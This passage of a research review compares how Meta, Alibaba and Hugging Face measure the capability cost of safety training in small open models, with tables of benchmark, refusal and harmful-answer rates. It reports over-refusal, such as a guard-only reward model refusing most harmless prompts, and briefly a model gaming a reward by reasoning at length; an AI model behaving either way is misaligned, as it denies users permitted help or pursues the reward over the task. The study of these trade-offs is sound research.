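For the most severe risks, Meta relied on tests of its larger models. Its studies of whether Llama helps people plan chemical or biological attacks used the 70B and 405B models, and its main studies of cyberattacks used the 405B. Meta argues that the results also apply to the 1B and 3B models because these are less capable. This argument, like Google's similar one for Gemma 3, is reasonable for dangerous capabilities. Unlike Google, Meta also warns that systems using smaller models will have a "different alignment profile and safety/helpfulness tradeoff" from larger systems. Meta doesn't say in the card which way the balance shifts, or by how much.

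Meta leaves the rest to application developers, who are to define their own safety policies, build a test set for their own use case, test and tune for safety before release, and add filters. For phones, Meta recommends Llama Guard 3 1B, a filter it made from Llama 3.2 1B and shrank from 2,858 to 438 megabytes. The SpinQuant version of the 1B model takes up 1,083 megabytes, so the filter adds about 40% to the storage an app needs. The filter may also increase refusals, since adding one in the larger models' tests lowered the rate of harmful answers but raised the rate of refusals.

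An app developer therefore has to find out how often the 1B model refuses harmless requests, although Meta had the test sets to measure this.

### Violation rate and false refusal rate

Those test sets come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which treats safety as a balance between two error rates. The violation rate, a kind of harmful-response rate, is the share of adversarial prompts that the model answers in a way that breaks Meta's safety policies. The false refusal rate measures over-refusal, or how often the model declines to help when a safe and useful answer was possible. Meta uses both rates for the same reason that XSTest includes both safe and unsafe prompts.

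Meta wrote "borderline" prompts to measure false refusals. These prompts resemble dangerous requests but have a safe answer. One asks how to steal the spotlight from a best friend who acts like the main character. The adversarial and borderline sets together contain more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, compared with 450 in XSTest. Error rates on these sets, as on Microsoft's red-team prompts, are higher than an ordinary user would encounter.

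Meta also used borderline prompts as training data. In fine-tuning, it paired them with helpful answers and mixed them with adversarial prompts, using a higher proportion of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas. It used both kinds of prompt again in DPO. The aim was to teach the model to distinguish dangerous prompts from those that only look similar, since training only on dangerous prompts would teach it to refuse both.

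The main results cover only the 405B model. On its own, it had a significantly lower violation rate than a competing open model but a higher false refusal rate. Meta acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the results because the prompts are internal, so it made the competitors anonymous.

Meta also ran helpfulness benchmarks during safety training to make sure safety improvements didn't reduce overall helpfulness. Microsoft made a similar statement about Phi-3, and Meta gives no more figures than Microsoft did. The nearest thing to a result is about attacks that fill a long prompt with up to 256 examples of bad behaviour. Meta writes that training against these attacks had little or no effect on false refusals and "most helpfulness metrics". The word "most" suggests at least one metric got worse, but Meta doesn't identify it.

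### How much safety data a smaller model needs

One experiment in the report is directly relevant to small models. Meta trained several versions of the 8B and 70B models, each on a different mix of safety and helpfulness data, and plotted each version's violation rate and false refusal rate.

The 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data in the fine-tuning mix to become about as safe as the 70B models. They also had a worse balance between the two error rates. Meta attributes this to larger models being better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones, which fits the gap in over-refusal between Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium. Meta therefore used different safety mixes for different model sizes, but the text doesn't give the proportions Meta tried or chose.

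The experiment is close to a with-and-without comparison, because each model's versions were trained on different amounts of safety data. But Meta reports only the two error rates, not the versions' MMLU or GSM8K scores, so the result is about over-refusal and doesn't show whether safety data lowers benchmark scores. It does suggest one way a small model might lose more, since a larger share of safety data leaves less room for maths and code if the fine-tuning mix has a fixed size.

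*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports how the amount of safety data affects over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. After training on 256 safety examples whose answers consisted only of a refusal, the model complied with 48% of the safe XSTest prompts. With 2,048 such examples, it complied with 16%. The extra examples barely improved safety, since compliance with harmful prompts was already 3% or less with the smallest set. When the answers gave the reason for not helping but left out the refusal statement, compliance with safe prompts stayed between 71% and 75% as the set grew from 256 to 1,024 examples, and compliance with harmful prompts was at most 6%. The content of the safety answers mattered at least as much as their number, which agrees with Meta's finding that the quality of safety data matters more than the quantity. The choice of answers could matter a great deal for a small model that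 needs a larger share of safety data.

### From 8B down to 1B

The same pattern is likely at 1B and 3B. If an 8B model finds it harder than a 70B model to distinguish a dangerous request from a borderline one, a 1B model should find it harder still. Meta's warning about smaller models supports this, as do Microsoft's XSTest results, in which Llama-3.2-3B refused more of the safe prompts than an earlier 8B Llama. Supporting several languages may add to the difficulty. Llama 3.2 officially supports eight, and Meta found that safety training in English didn't transfer readily to other languages and that each one needed its own data.

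Comparing two model sizes can show that smaller models need a larger share of safety data, but not whether that share rises steadily as models shrink or jumps at some point. The 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models also differ from Llama 3 in more than size. They learned from the predictions of the 8B and 70B models and may have picked up some of the larger models' ability to tell similar requests apart. Meta doesn't disclose which data mix it used for them. "The same set of safety mitigations" could mean the 8B mix or a new one with more safety data, and the two could produce quite different rates of over-refusal.

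The finding therefore suggests that the 1B model would over-refuse more than the 8B model at the same level of safety. Meta could test this by running its existing prompts on both models.

### Meta's later small models

Meta has since released the weights of several other small models under a licence that permits only noncommercial research. The European Open Source AI Index's *MobileLLM* lists one of them, MobileLLM-R1.5, a reasoning model with 950 million parameters from October 2025. Two others have more documentation.

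MobileLLM-Pro, with 1.08 billion parameters, also appeared in October 2025. Meta's *MobileLLM-P1 Model Card* describes three phases of instruction tuning, the last of which trained the model for safety and self-identification (answering correctly when a user asks what model it is). Huber and colleagues are unusually direct about the trade-off, writing that in this phase "we trade-off benchmark performance" to reach the desired level of safety and self-identification. Comparing scores from just before and just after this phase would have measured the safety tax, apart from any effect of the self-identification data. The report gives before-and-after averages for distillation, long-text training, the merging of specialist models and compression, but none for this phase, and it has no safety scores.

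Huber and colleagues also ran an experiment that looks like a comparison of training with and without safety data. In the second phase, they left out each of seven datasets in turn, including one called Nemotron Safety, and measured the effect on different abilities. They chart the results and name only the two datasets whose removal mattered most, a science set and the Tülu 3 data. Nemotron Safety made up only about 30,000 of the 7.64 million examples (0.4%). Leaving it out also didn't remove all safety training, because the Tülu 3 data contains even more safety prompts. A small effect in this test would therefore be weak evidence of how safety data as a whole affects capability.

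*MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest family, three models designed for phones. They have between 1.3 and 5.3 billion parameters but use fewer than a billion for each token. None of the four training stages is dedicated to safety. Meta released the weights in August 2026 with a card for the smallest instruction-tuned version, *MobileMoE-S-SFT*, that lists more than twenty capability scores and no safety results.

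According to the same card, the released MobileMoE model was briefly trained further on self-identification and then averaged 47.2 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 46.7 in the paper. Meta reported this half-point change from a minor adjustment, but gave no figure for the loss it had acknowledged in MobileLLM-Pro.

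## Alibaba's Qwen: losses shown for reasoning, safety measured in a separate paper

Qwen is a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The main Qwen3 report, from May 2025, contains no safety scores. It shows that the later stages of training made one model worse at hard problems, a loss the developers say they accepted. A separate Alibaba paper from that autumn, mainly about a content filter, gives capability scores for the small model Qwen3-4B before and after training with a safety reward. The documents for Phi, Gemma and Llama 3.2 contain nothing comparable.

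### From a safety table to a data label

In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) list safety with code, maths, instruction following, creative writing and role-play as areas in which they generated training examples automatically. They also used an optimiser intended to "mitigate the alignment tax", but don't say how large the tax was. The safety section of their evaluation has a table of harmful-response rates for the 72-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 and a Mixtral model. The table omits the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, which Alibaba designed for phones, earphones and smart glasses.

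*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) names eight areas in which Alibaba expanded the fine-tuning data for the next generation, and safety isn't among them. Harmlessness appears in the last step of reinforcement learning, where a reward model judged it alongside truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance and lack of bias.

Post-training as a whole made the small Qwen2.5 models safer. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), an outside test in five languages, scored the 3B base model 52.5 out of 100 for safety on English cybercrime prompts and the instruction-tuned version 96.9. Microsoft later tested the instruction-tuned version and found it was still easy to jailbreak.

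*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. It mentions safety only as one of the labels that the team attached to more than 30 trillion tokens of pre-training text to help filter and combine it. It omits the safety table that appeared in the Qwen2 report. It lists five benchmarks under "alignment", but these test instruction following, open-ended chat and writing.

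The main tables give 179 scores for the three models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and none of them measures harmful answers or over-refusal. The Qwen3 report covers mathematics in far more detail. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or answer straight away, and Alibaba tested both modes. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a US competition for strong school mathematicians, the 0.6B model scores 15.1 with reasoning on and 2.6 with it off. An appendix also gives this model's score on AIME problems in Thai.

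### Gains and losses in the small models

Three benchmarks appear under the same name in the tables for both the base models and the instruction-tuned models. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, MMMLU is MMLU translated into other languages, and INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, reasoning on | Instruction-tuned, reasoning off |
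|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 0.6B | 51.3 | 55.6 | 44.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.7B | 61.7 | 73.9 | 64.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 4B | 72.8 | 83.7 | 77.3 |
| MMMLU | 0.6B | 50.2 | 43.1 | 37.1 |
| MMMLU | 1.7B | 63.3 | 59.1 | 48.3 |
| MMMLU | 4B | 71.4 | 69.8 | 61.7 |
| INCLUDE | 0.6B | 34.3 | 35.9 | 34.4 |
| INCLUDE | 1.7B | 45.6 | 51.8 | 42.6 |
| INCLUDE | 4B | 56.3 | 61.8 | 53.8 |

On MMLU-Redux, post-training raised the 0.6B model's score by about 4 points or lowered it by about 7, depending on whether reasoning was on. On MMMLU, all three models scored lower after post-training in both modes, and the 1.7B model's score fell by 15 points with reasoning off.

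These losses are large, but the test conditions also changed. Alibaba gave the base models five worked examples on each of these benchmarks and doesn't say whether the instruction-tuned models received any. It also tested the instruction-tuned models on only a tenth of the questions in MMMLU and INCLUDE. As with Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, the difference in scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

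### Small models that learned from larger ones

Alibaba post-trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages. It instead used distillation from those models to train the dense models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, along with a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token.

Distillation had two phases. In the first, Alibaba trained each small model on answers that a larger "teacher" model had written, some with reasoning and some without. In the second, the small model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token closer to those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or the 235B model. In an experiment on the 8B model with maths and code problems, the second phase raised the score on the 2024 AIME problems from 55.0 to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours.

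A small model trained by distillation can learn to refuse dangerous requests from the same process that teaches it maths and conversation. Qwen3-4B may therefore never have had a separate safety stage, in which case there is no saved version from just before it. Alibaba could still compare models with and without safety training by repeating the distillation without harmful prompts, or with a teacher that had no safety training. This would be more practical than repeating full post-training because distillation takes less compute. But the report doesn't say whether the prompts included harmful requests.

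### The loss that Alibaba accepted

The Qwen3 report has a stage table for the 32B model. It starts after the second stage of post-training, when the model had learned to reason at length and had practised on problems with checkable answers. The third stage taught it to answer without long reasoning as well. The fourth used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, using software tools and writing answers that people prefer. These are nine of the twelve benchmarks with scores for all three stages, with reasoning on:

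| Benchmark | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding problems) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| CounterFactQA (questions with false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
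| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

Eight of the twelve scores rose, including tool use by 22 points and IFEval by 12. AIME fell by 2.4 points, LiveCodeBench by 2.7, and MMLU-Redux and GPQA by half a point or less each.

The developers suggest that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to solve complex problems. They write that they chose to "accept this performance trade-off" to make the model more versatile. Google and Meta were less open about the losses in Gemma 3 and MobileLLM-Pro.

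The explanation is plausible, but Alibaba didn't report an experiment to test it. The AIME loss is less than one of the 30 problems. Since Alibaba averaged 64 attempts at each problem, sampling luck probably doesn't explain the whole loss, though another training run might have given a different result. The loss on hard problems also occurred only with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the fourth stage raised the AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0.

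The report doesn't link these losses to safety, and safety doesn't appear in its lists of data and tasks for the two stages. One of the three kinds of reward in the fourth stage came from a model trained on human preferences. People may have preferred safer answers, but the table couldn't isolate that effect. The 32B model is well above the size usually called small, and Alibaba gives no similar table for the models distilled from it.

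### Training Qwen3-4B with a safety reward

Qwen3Guard is a set of filters with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They label a prompt or an answer as safe, unsafe or controversial, and can detect refusals. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) mainly describes how well the filters work, but it also reports using the 4B filter to train Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning.

The training prompts were harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of plain and disguised requests. The developers had Qwen3-4B answer each prompt eight times and dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because such prompts would teach the model little. This left about 13,700 examples for training with reasoning on and 6,700 with reasoning off.

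They tried two rewards. The "guard-only" reward gives the model 1 point if the filter labels both its reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. A model can earn this reward simply by refusing everything. To prevent that, the "hybrid" reward also uses a helpfulness score *h* from a separate reward model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

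The hybrid reward usually penalizes a refusal less than an unsafe answer, and it scores a safe and helpful answer highest. Because every training prompt was harmful, this encourages the model to find something harmless to say even to dangerous requests, rather than flatly refuse. In one example, a user asks how someone could make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental, supposedly for a thriller. The original model invents a mechanism hidden in the staircase, while the model trained with the hybrid reward discusses the character's motives, false clues and the consequences of the crime.

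For the test, Zhao and colleagues used another 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones from WildJailbreak. They didn't let Qwen3Guard judge the answers, because the model might have learned to exploit its mistakes. A large Qwen model and WildGuard, a filter from another developer, judged safety instead, and WildGuard also counted the refusals. All figures are percentages, and higher is better except for refusals, where the best rate depends on the prompts:

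| Measure | Reasoning off: original | Guard-only | Hybrid | Reasoning on: original | Guard-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers (Qwen judge) | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Safe answers (WildGuard) | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Refusals | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| ArenaHard v2 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
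| LiveCodeBench v6 | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 48.4 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| GPQA | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

The columns for the original model give safety figures that the main Qwen3 report lacks. On this deliberately difficult test, the Qwen judge rated fewer than half of Qwen3-4B's answers as safe. Both rewards greatly increased that share. Zhao and colleagues cite WildGuard's figures in their summary of the hybrid version, a rise from about 60% to over 97%. The stricter Qwen judge still rated 13.5% of the hybrid version's answers as unsafe with reasoning off and 16.6% with reasoning on.

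### What the safety reward cost

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the guard-only reward had no noticeable effect on the three objective benchmarks (AIME, LiveCodeBench and GPQA), and that the hybrid version retained "high general capability". The results with reasoning off support this. The three benchmarks averaged 29.1 for both the original model and the guard-only version, and 28.9 for the hybrid version.

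The scores are less reassuring with reasoning on. The average fell from 56.6 to 55.4 with the guard-only reward and to 54.1 with the hybrid reward. The hybrid version lost 2.1 points on AIME, 0.9 on LiveCodeBench and 4.7 on GPQA. The GPQA loss deserved a comment, particularly as the guard-only version also lost 2.8 points on that test.

The 4.7-point drop may not be an exact measure of the loss in capability. The original model's AIME and GPQA scores match those in the main Qwen3 report to the decimal. Reasoning models give somewhat different answers each time, so the developers probably copied these scores instead of running the tests again. A small change in the test set-up between the two papers could then account for part of the drop. Chance could also play a part, because GPQA's Diamond set, which the main report used, has only 198 questions. The developers don't say how many times the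 new models answered each one. Chance could explain a difference of this size if they answered once, but it would be a much less likely explanation if the developers averaged ten answers per question, as they did for the main report.

Even if the loss is real, its cause is also uncertain. The hybrid reward, which trained the model to be both safe and helpful, lowered AIME and GPQA scores more than the guard-only reward did, even though the guard-only version became far more inclined to refuse. Optimising for the helpfulness score may therefore have caused some of the loss. A third run with only the helpfulness reward would have tested this. The guard-only run comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training but, like the experiment by Huang and colleagues, it lacked a control run on data unrelated to safety.

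The guard-only version's main drawback is over-refusal, which barely affects its objective benchmark scores. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, this version answered only about 75 of them with reasoning off. Even if all 75 were harmless, it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts, or 64%. Yet its AIME and GPQA scores in that mode rose slightly, and it lost only one point on ArenaHard.

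The hybrid version's published refusal rate of 5.3% is weak evidence about over-refusal. It amounts to about 117 refusals, which could all have been responses to harmful prompts or could have included more than half of the 210 harmless ones. Widespread over-refusal is unlikely because the reward discourages refusals, and the higher ArenaHard scores also suggest this. A separate refusal rate for the harmless prompts would have settled the question without extra testing.

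The experiment is still the most direct measurement of a safety tax that any of these developers has published for a small model. It reports safety, refusals and capability in one table for two versions trained from the same model. But it measures the losses from adding more safety training to a finished model, not those from whatever safety training Qwen3-4B had already received. Readers of the main Qwen3 report would also have no reason to look for these results in a later paper about filters.

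### Filtering the answers instead

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to make Qwen3-4B safer without retraining it. A version of the filter checks each token as the model writes. When the filter detects unsafe text, a program called CARE removes the latest part of the answer and steers the model towards a safer continuation, making up to five attempts.

With reasoning off, the Qwen judge rated 85.7% of the resulting answers as safe, almost the same as for the hybrid version. With reasoning on, it rated 72.0% as safe, well below the hybrid version's 83.4%. The procedure doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model can't lose knowledge or skill from it. But users wait longer, for an average of 70 extra tokens with reasoning off and 101 with reasoning on.

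A filter can also interrupt a harmless answer by mistake. The developers report that a Qwen judge rated the filtered answers higher in quality than the unfiltered ones, but they don't give AIME, LiveCodeBench or GPQA scores with the filter running. Those scores would have allowed a comparison with the losses from retraining.

### Qwen3.5: a blog post and model cards

Alibaba has documented its newer small models differently. The Qwen3.5 series of 2026 includes models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the 9B model's card cites an Alibaba blog post as the official source. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) dates that post to February and cites it for Qwen3.5, but cites technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Alibaba did publish a full report, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han,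 Yang and colleagues, 2026), on a related model that also handles sound.

The small models' capability results are easy to find. VentureBeat reported that the 4B model scored 74.0 and the 9B model 83.2 on problems from a Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament. A copy of the model card for the two smallest models, Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 0.8B*, lists results for tool use and many languages. On one tool-use benchmark, the 2B model scores 43.6 and the 0.8B model 25.3. Another copy, AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 2B*, lists the image benchmarks right after the language benchmarks, with no safety table between them.

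## Hugging Face's SmolLM: an open training record with little on safety

Hugging Face, which runs the website where many developers publish open models, also trains its own small models, called SmolLM. It publishes far more about their training than Microsoft, Google, Meta or Alibaba do about theirs, including datasets, code and many intermediate versions. But its main documents on SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 contain no safety scores, and neither model had a training stage devoted to safety.

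### SmolLM2: filtering instead of refusals

In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) describe a model with 1.7 billion parameters and two smaller ones with 360 million and 135 million. They give the proportions of web text, code and maths in each phase of the largest model's pre-training, and list the sources of the 1.1 million examples in SmolTalk, the dataset they built for fine-tuning.

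None of SmolTalk's 13 sources is a safety dataset. The largest is MagPie-Ultra, 431,000 conversations the team generated with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The others cover tasks such as rewriting, summarising, maths, coding and using software tools. Safety comes up only in the preparation of MagPie-Ultra, where the team used two smaller Llama models, including a Llama Guard filter, to check the generated instructions for quality and safety.

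Hugging Face filtered dangerous requests out of SmolLM2's training data, which left the model with few examples of declining anything. SmolLM2 may still have learned some refusals from Llama 405B, which answered the remaining requests and could have declined a few. Microsoft and Meta do nearly the opposite, adding dangerous requests to their training data.

For preference optimisation, the team tried several public datasets and chose UltraFeedback because it gave the most consistent improvements across benchmarks. The improvements they name are in chat, general knowledge and maths.

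The paper ends with an impact statement that acknowledges many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The machine-learning conference ICML offers authors this stock sentence, so its inclusion is little evidence of how carefully the team considered the risks.

### Losses without safety data

SmolLM2's post-training included no dedicated safety data, yet its scores still fell on several tests, which makes it useful for interpreting other developers' reports. PIQA, one of the tests in this table, measures common sense about physical objects.

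| Benchmark | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 60.5 | 51.7 | −8.8 |
| PIQA | 77.6 | 74.4 | −3.2 |
| HellaSwag | 68.7 | 66.1 | −2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.4 | 19.3 | −0.1 |
| HumanEval | 22.6 | 28.1 | +5.5 |
| MATH | 11.6 | 21.0 | +9.4 |
| GSM8K | 31.1 | 48.8 | +17.7 |

The tables for the base and instruction-tuned models list the same number of worked examples for GSM8K and for MATH, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most of those for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2. Ben Allal and colleagues don't say whether they gave the instruction-tuned model the questions in chat format, which could account for some of the losses. SmolLM2 shows that a loss of 8.8 points on ARC can occur without any safety data, though a reader who saw the same table for a model with heavy safety training might blame that data.

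The team also measured how adding maths data affected other scores. They fine-tuned the base model on a general instruction mix, then repeated the run with a mix of 80% general data and 20% maths problems from a dataset called MetaMathQA. The GSM8K score rose from 19.9 to 47.1, while IFEval fell from 48.2 to 45.0 and the harder part of ARC from 38.9 to 36.8. The team ran this comparison for three maths datasets and could have run it for a safety dataset.

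### Looking for safety data in SmolLM3

SmolLM3, released in July 2025, has 3 billion parameters, supports six languages and can answer with or without long reasoning. The blog post announcing it, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), gives the training recipe in unusual detail. Post-training covered maths, code, general reasoning, instruction following, several languages and tool use. The post doesn't mention safety data, red teaming or safety tests.

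The results in Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* model card include a row labelled "Alignment", but its benchmark is MixEval Hard, a set of general questions. The limitations section warns that the model's text may be inaccurate, inconsistent or biased. It doesn't mention that the model might help with a dangerous request or refuse a harmless one.

SmolLM3's preference training probably did include some safety data. Hugging Face used Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a more stable variant of DPO, and took the data for the non-reasoning mode from the Tülu 3 preference dataset. About 15% of Tülu 3's DPO prompts concerned safety and non-compliance. Hugging Face doesn't say whether it kept that proportion, but if it did, around 25,000 of the 169,000 preference pairs in SmolLM3's final run were about safety.

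For SmolLM3's reasoning mode, Hugging Face reused the Tülu 3 prompts but generated new answers. It marked the answer from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as better and the one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as worse. This is a sensible shortcut for maths, where the larger model is usually right. But if Qwen3-32B complied with a harmful request and Qwen3-0.6B refused, the pair would train SmolLM3 to comply.

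### The long-context loss and its repair

Hugging Face does report one loss. After preference training, SmolLM3 was better at maths, science, coding, chat and other areas but worse at RULER, the long-text test on which Gemma 3 also lost points.

SmolLM3 went through these stages after its main pre-training:

| Stage | Data | Main effect that Hugging Face reports |
|---|---|---|
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens | Model can handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens |
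| Reasoning mid-training | 35 billion tokens, four passes | Large gains in maths and coding, loss on long texts |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 billion tokens, four passes | Two modes, with and without reasoning |
| Preference optimisation (APO) | 169,000 pairs | Gains on most tests |
| Merging | None | Long-text performance recovers |

The team noticed the loss after preference optimisation but traced it to the reasoning mid-training two stages earlier, though the blog post doesn't describe how. The post also says the preference data was limited to 24,000 tokens per example because nearly all of the reasoning data was shorter. But short preference data doesn't always do harm. Ben Allal and colleagues trained SmolLM2 on preference examples of at most 1,024 tokens and found no damage to its ability to handle 8,000 tokens.

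In earlier experiments, mid-training on reasoning nearly tripled the model's scores on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench with reasoning on. Hugging Face therefore kept this stage and repaired the damage through merging, which combines the parameters of several trained models without further training.

The merge had two steps. The team first combined the checkpoints from preference training into a "soup", a single model made by averaging their parameters. It then took a weighted average of the soup and an earlier checkpoint that was good at long texts:

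$$\theta_{\text{released}} = 0.9\,\theta_{\text{soup}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{long}} = \theta_{\text{long}} + 0.9\,(\theta_{\text{soup}} - \theta_{\text{long}})$$

Each θ is the full set of a model's parameters. As the right-hand side shows, the released model keeps nine-tenths of the difference between the two checkpoints. A weight of only 0.1 might be enough because a model's score doesn't change in proportion to its parameters, so undoing a small part of the change can recover most of a lost skill while leaving the new ones nearly intact. The team found that weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked best.

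According to the blog post, the merge recovered the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The model card gives the base scores as 76.35 at 32,000 tokens, 67.85 at 64,000 and 61.03 at 128,000. Neither document gives the score just before or just after the merge, and the card's tables for the instruction-tuned model omit RULER. Readers therefore can't tell how many points the model had lost before the merge, or how the merge affected scores on other tests, though the post says that performance held up across a wide range of tasks.

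Google, by contrast, published Gemma 3's RULER scores but did not explain the losses. Hugging Face's explanation makes it more plausible that Gemma's loss also had little to do with safety data.

Merging could also weaken refusals. If SmolLM3 learned to refuse some requests during preference training, removing a tenth of the change in weights might undo some of that learning, and none of the published tests would detect it.

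### What the playbook adds

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a long account of how the team built SmolLM3, including their mistakes. It helps explain why they found the long-context loss so late. They had chosen RULER as one of nine benchmarks for post-training, but they were in a hurry and didn't have the test ready until a few days before the release. They call this a mistake and write that they should have agreed earlier on which of the base model's abilities to protect. The lack of time may also be why they merged checkpoints instead of retraining.

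The other eight benchmarks cover maths (two tests), coding, science, instruction following, general questions, tool use and knowledge in several languages. None tests for harmful answers or over-refusal, so either could have become more or less common without the team noticing.

That possibility is real, because the team missed another large fault in the same way. An early version ignored every instruction to adopt a persona, such as a pirate, because a bug had deleted the system message from every training example. The benchmark scores looked fine and didn't change when the team fixed the bug, which they had discovered only by chatting with the model. This version would also have ignored any safety rules a company wrote into the system message.

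In early fine-tuning experiments with two modes, one with reasoning and one without, data for one mode had little effect on the other, except in coding and instruction following. Refusals taught without reasoning might therefore not carry over when reasoning is on, so a developer who adds safety training would need to test both modes.

The team also reports choices that didn't fully work. Training on more than 100,000 preference pairs somewhat reduced performance with reasoning on, yet the final run used 169,000. They skipped reinforcement learning because they lacked time and the model was already the best of its size. When they later tried it on maths problems with reasoning switched off, the model began to reason at length anyway because this earned more reward, so they had to add a penalty for long answers.

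### What an outsider could compute

*SmolLM3 Checkpoints* describes a collection of saved versions of the model. The collection contains 118 from the main pre-training, saved about every 94 billion tokens, later ones from long-context training, reasoning mid-training, fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and the two models merged to make the final one. The training code and evaluation scripts are public, and the European Open Source AI Index's *SmolLM* lists the data and weights of both the base and final models as available.

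With these, an outsider can fill most of the gaps in the blog post. Running RULER on each checkpoint would show how large the long-context loss was and whether it began with the reasoning stage. Repeating the merge with other weights would show how much maths or coding performance is lost for each point of long-context recovery. Running XSTest and a set of harmful prompts on the same checkpoints would supply the safety scores that Hugging Face left out and show at which stage, if any, the model started to refuse.

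None of this would measure a safety tax, because SmolLM3 had no separate safety stage with a checkpoint before and after it. Comparing the versions before and after preference optimisation wouldn't isolate the effect of any safety pairs inherited from Tülu 3, because that stage also trained on all the other pairs. The safety tax is unknown rather than zero, since the absence of a safety stage doesn't show how much capability SmolLM3 would have lost to one.

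Outsiders can make the missing comparison themselves with the released material. One way is to start from the fine-tuned checkpoint and run the preference training twice, with and without the safety prompts in the preference data. If Hugging Face did keep those prompts, the difference between the two models would show how much capability was lost to safety at that step. Another way is to add a safety stage to the finished model and test it before and after, ideally with a control run on unrelated data. Outsiders can run the second experiment on other developers' small models, but seldom the first, because the post-training data isn't public.

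People outside Hugging Face have reused its training recipes. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes applying SmolLM3's post-training steps to Llama 3.2 1B, and researchers have run safety experiments with the SmolLM2 recipe.

### Whether a research release needs a safety section

Hugging Face arguably has no obligation to include a safety section. Its reports are meant to show how to train a good small model, and they do that better than those of any larger company. A model with 3 billion parameters adds little to what a malicious user can already get from stronger open models such as Qwen3-4B. Safety training would also offer limited protection, because anyone with the weights can train refusals away. A developer who needs a safer model has everything required to make one.

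These are fair reasons for not spending months on safety training, but weaker ones for not testing the finished model, because Hugging Face also releases SmolLM3 to people who aren't researchers. The card recommends using the models as "assistive tools", and the licence allows commercial use. The company's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which follows a European Union template, classes SmolLM3 as a general-purpose AI model. On its organisation page, Hugging Face offers a version that runs as a chatbot in a web browser, and lists 91,500 downloads for the instruction-tuned model and 8,290 for the base model. Some of those users are surely researchers, but the ratio suggests that most people want the assistant.

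The EU summary comes closest to discussing safety, in its section on removing illegal content. Hugging Face leaves that removal to each dataset's curators and notes that most of them select for educational text, which makes illegal material less likely. AIAL's *SmolLM3-3B* (2026), an outside assessment, gave the summary a B+ for both transparency and usefulness. Those grades cover only the description of the training data, so a developer can earn them without disclosing how the model responds to requests for help with crimes.

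A basic safety test would have taken little extra work. XSTest has fewer prompts than IFEval, which the team used to guide post-training. App developers could have used XSTest's refusal rates on safe and unsafe prompts to judge whether SmolLM3 needs a separate filter, even if the rates showed that it refuses almost nothing.

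## Apple's on-device models: a measured cost for compression, none for safety

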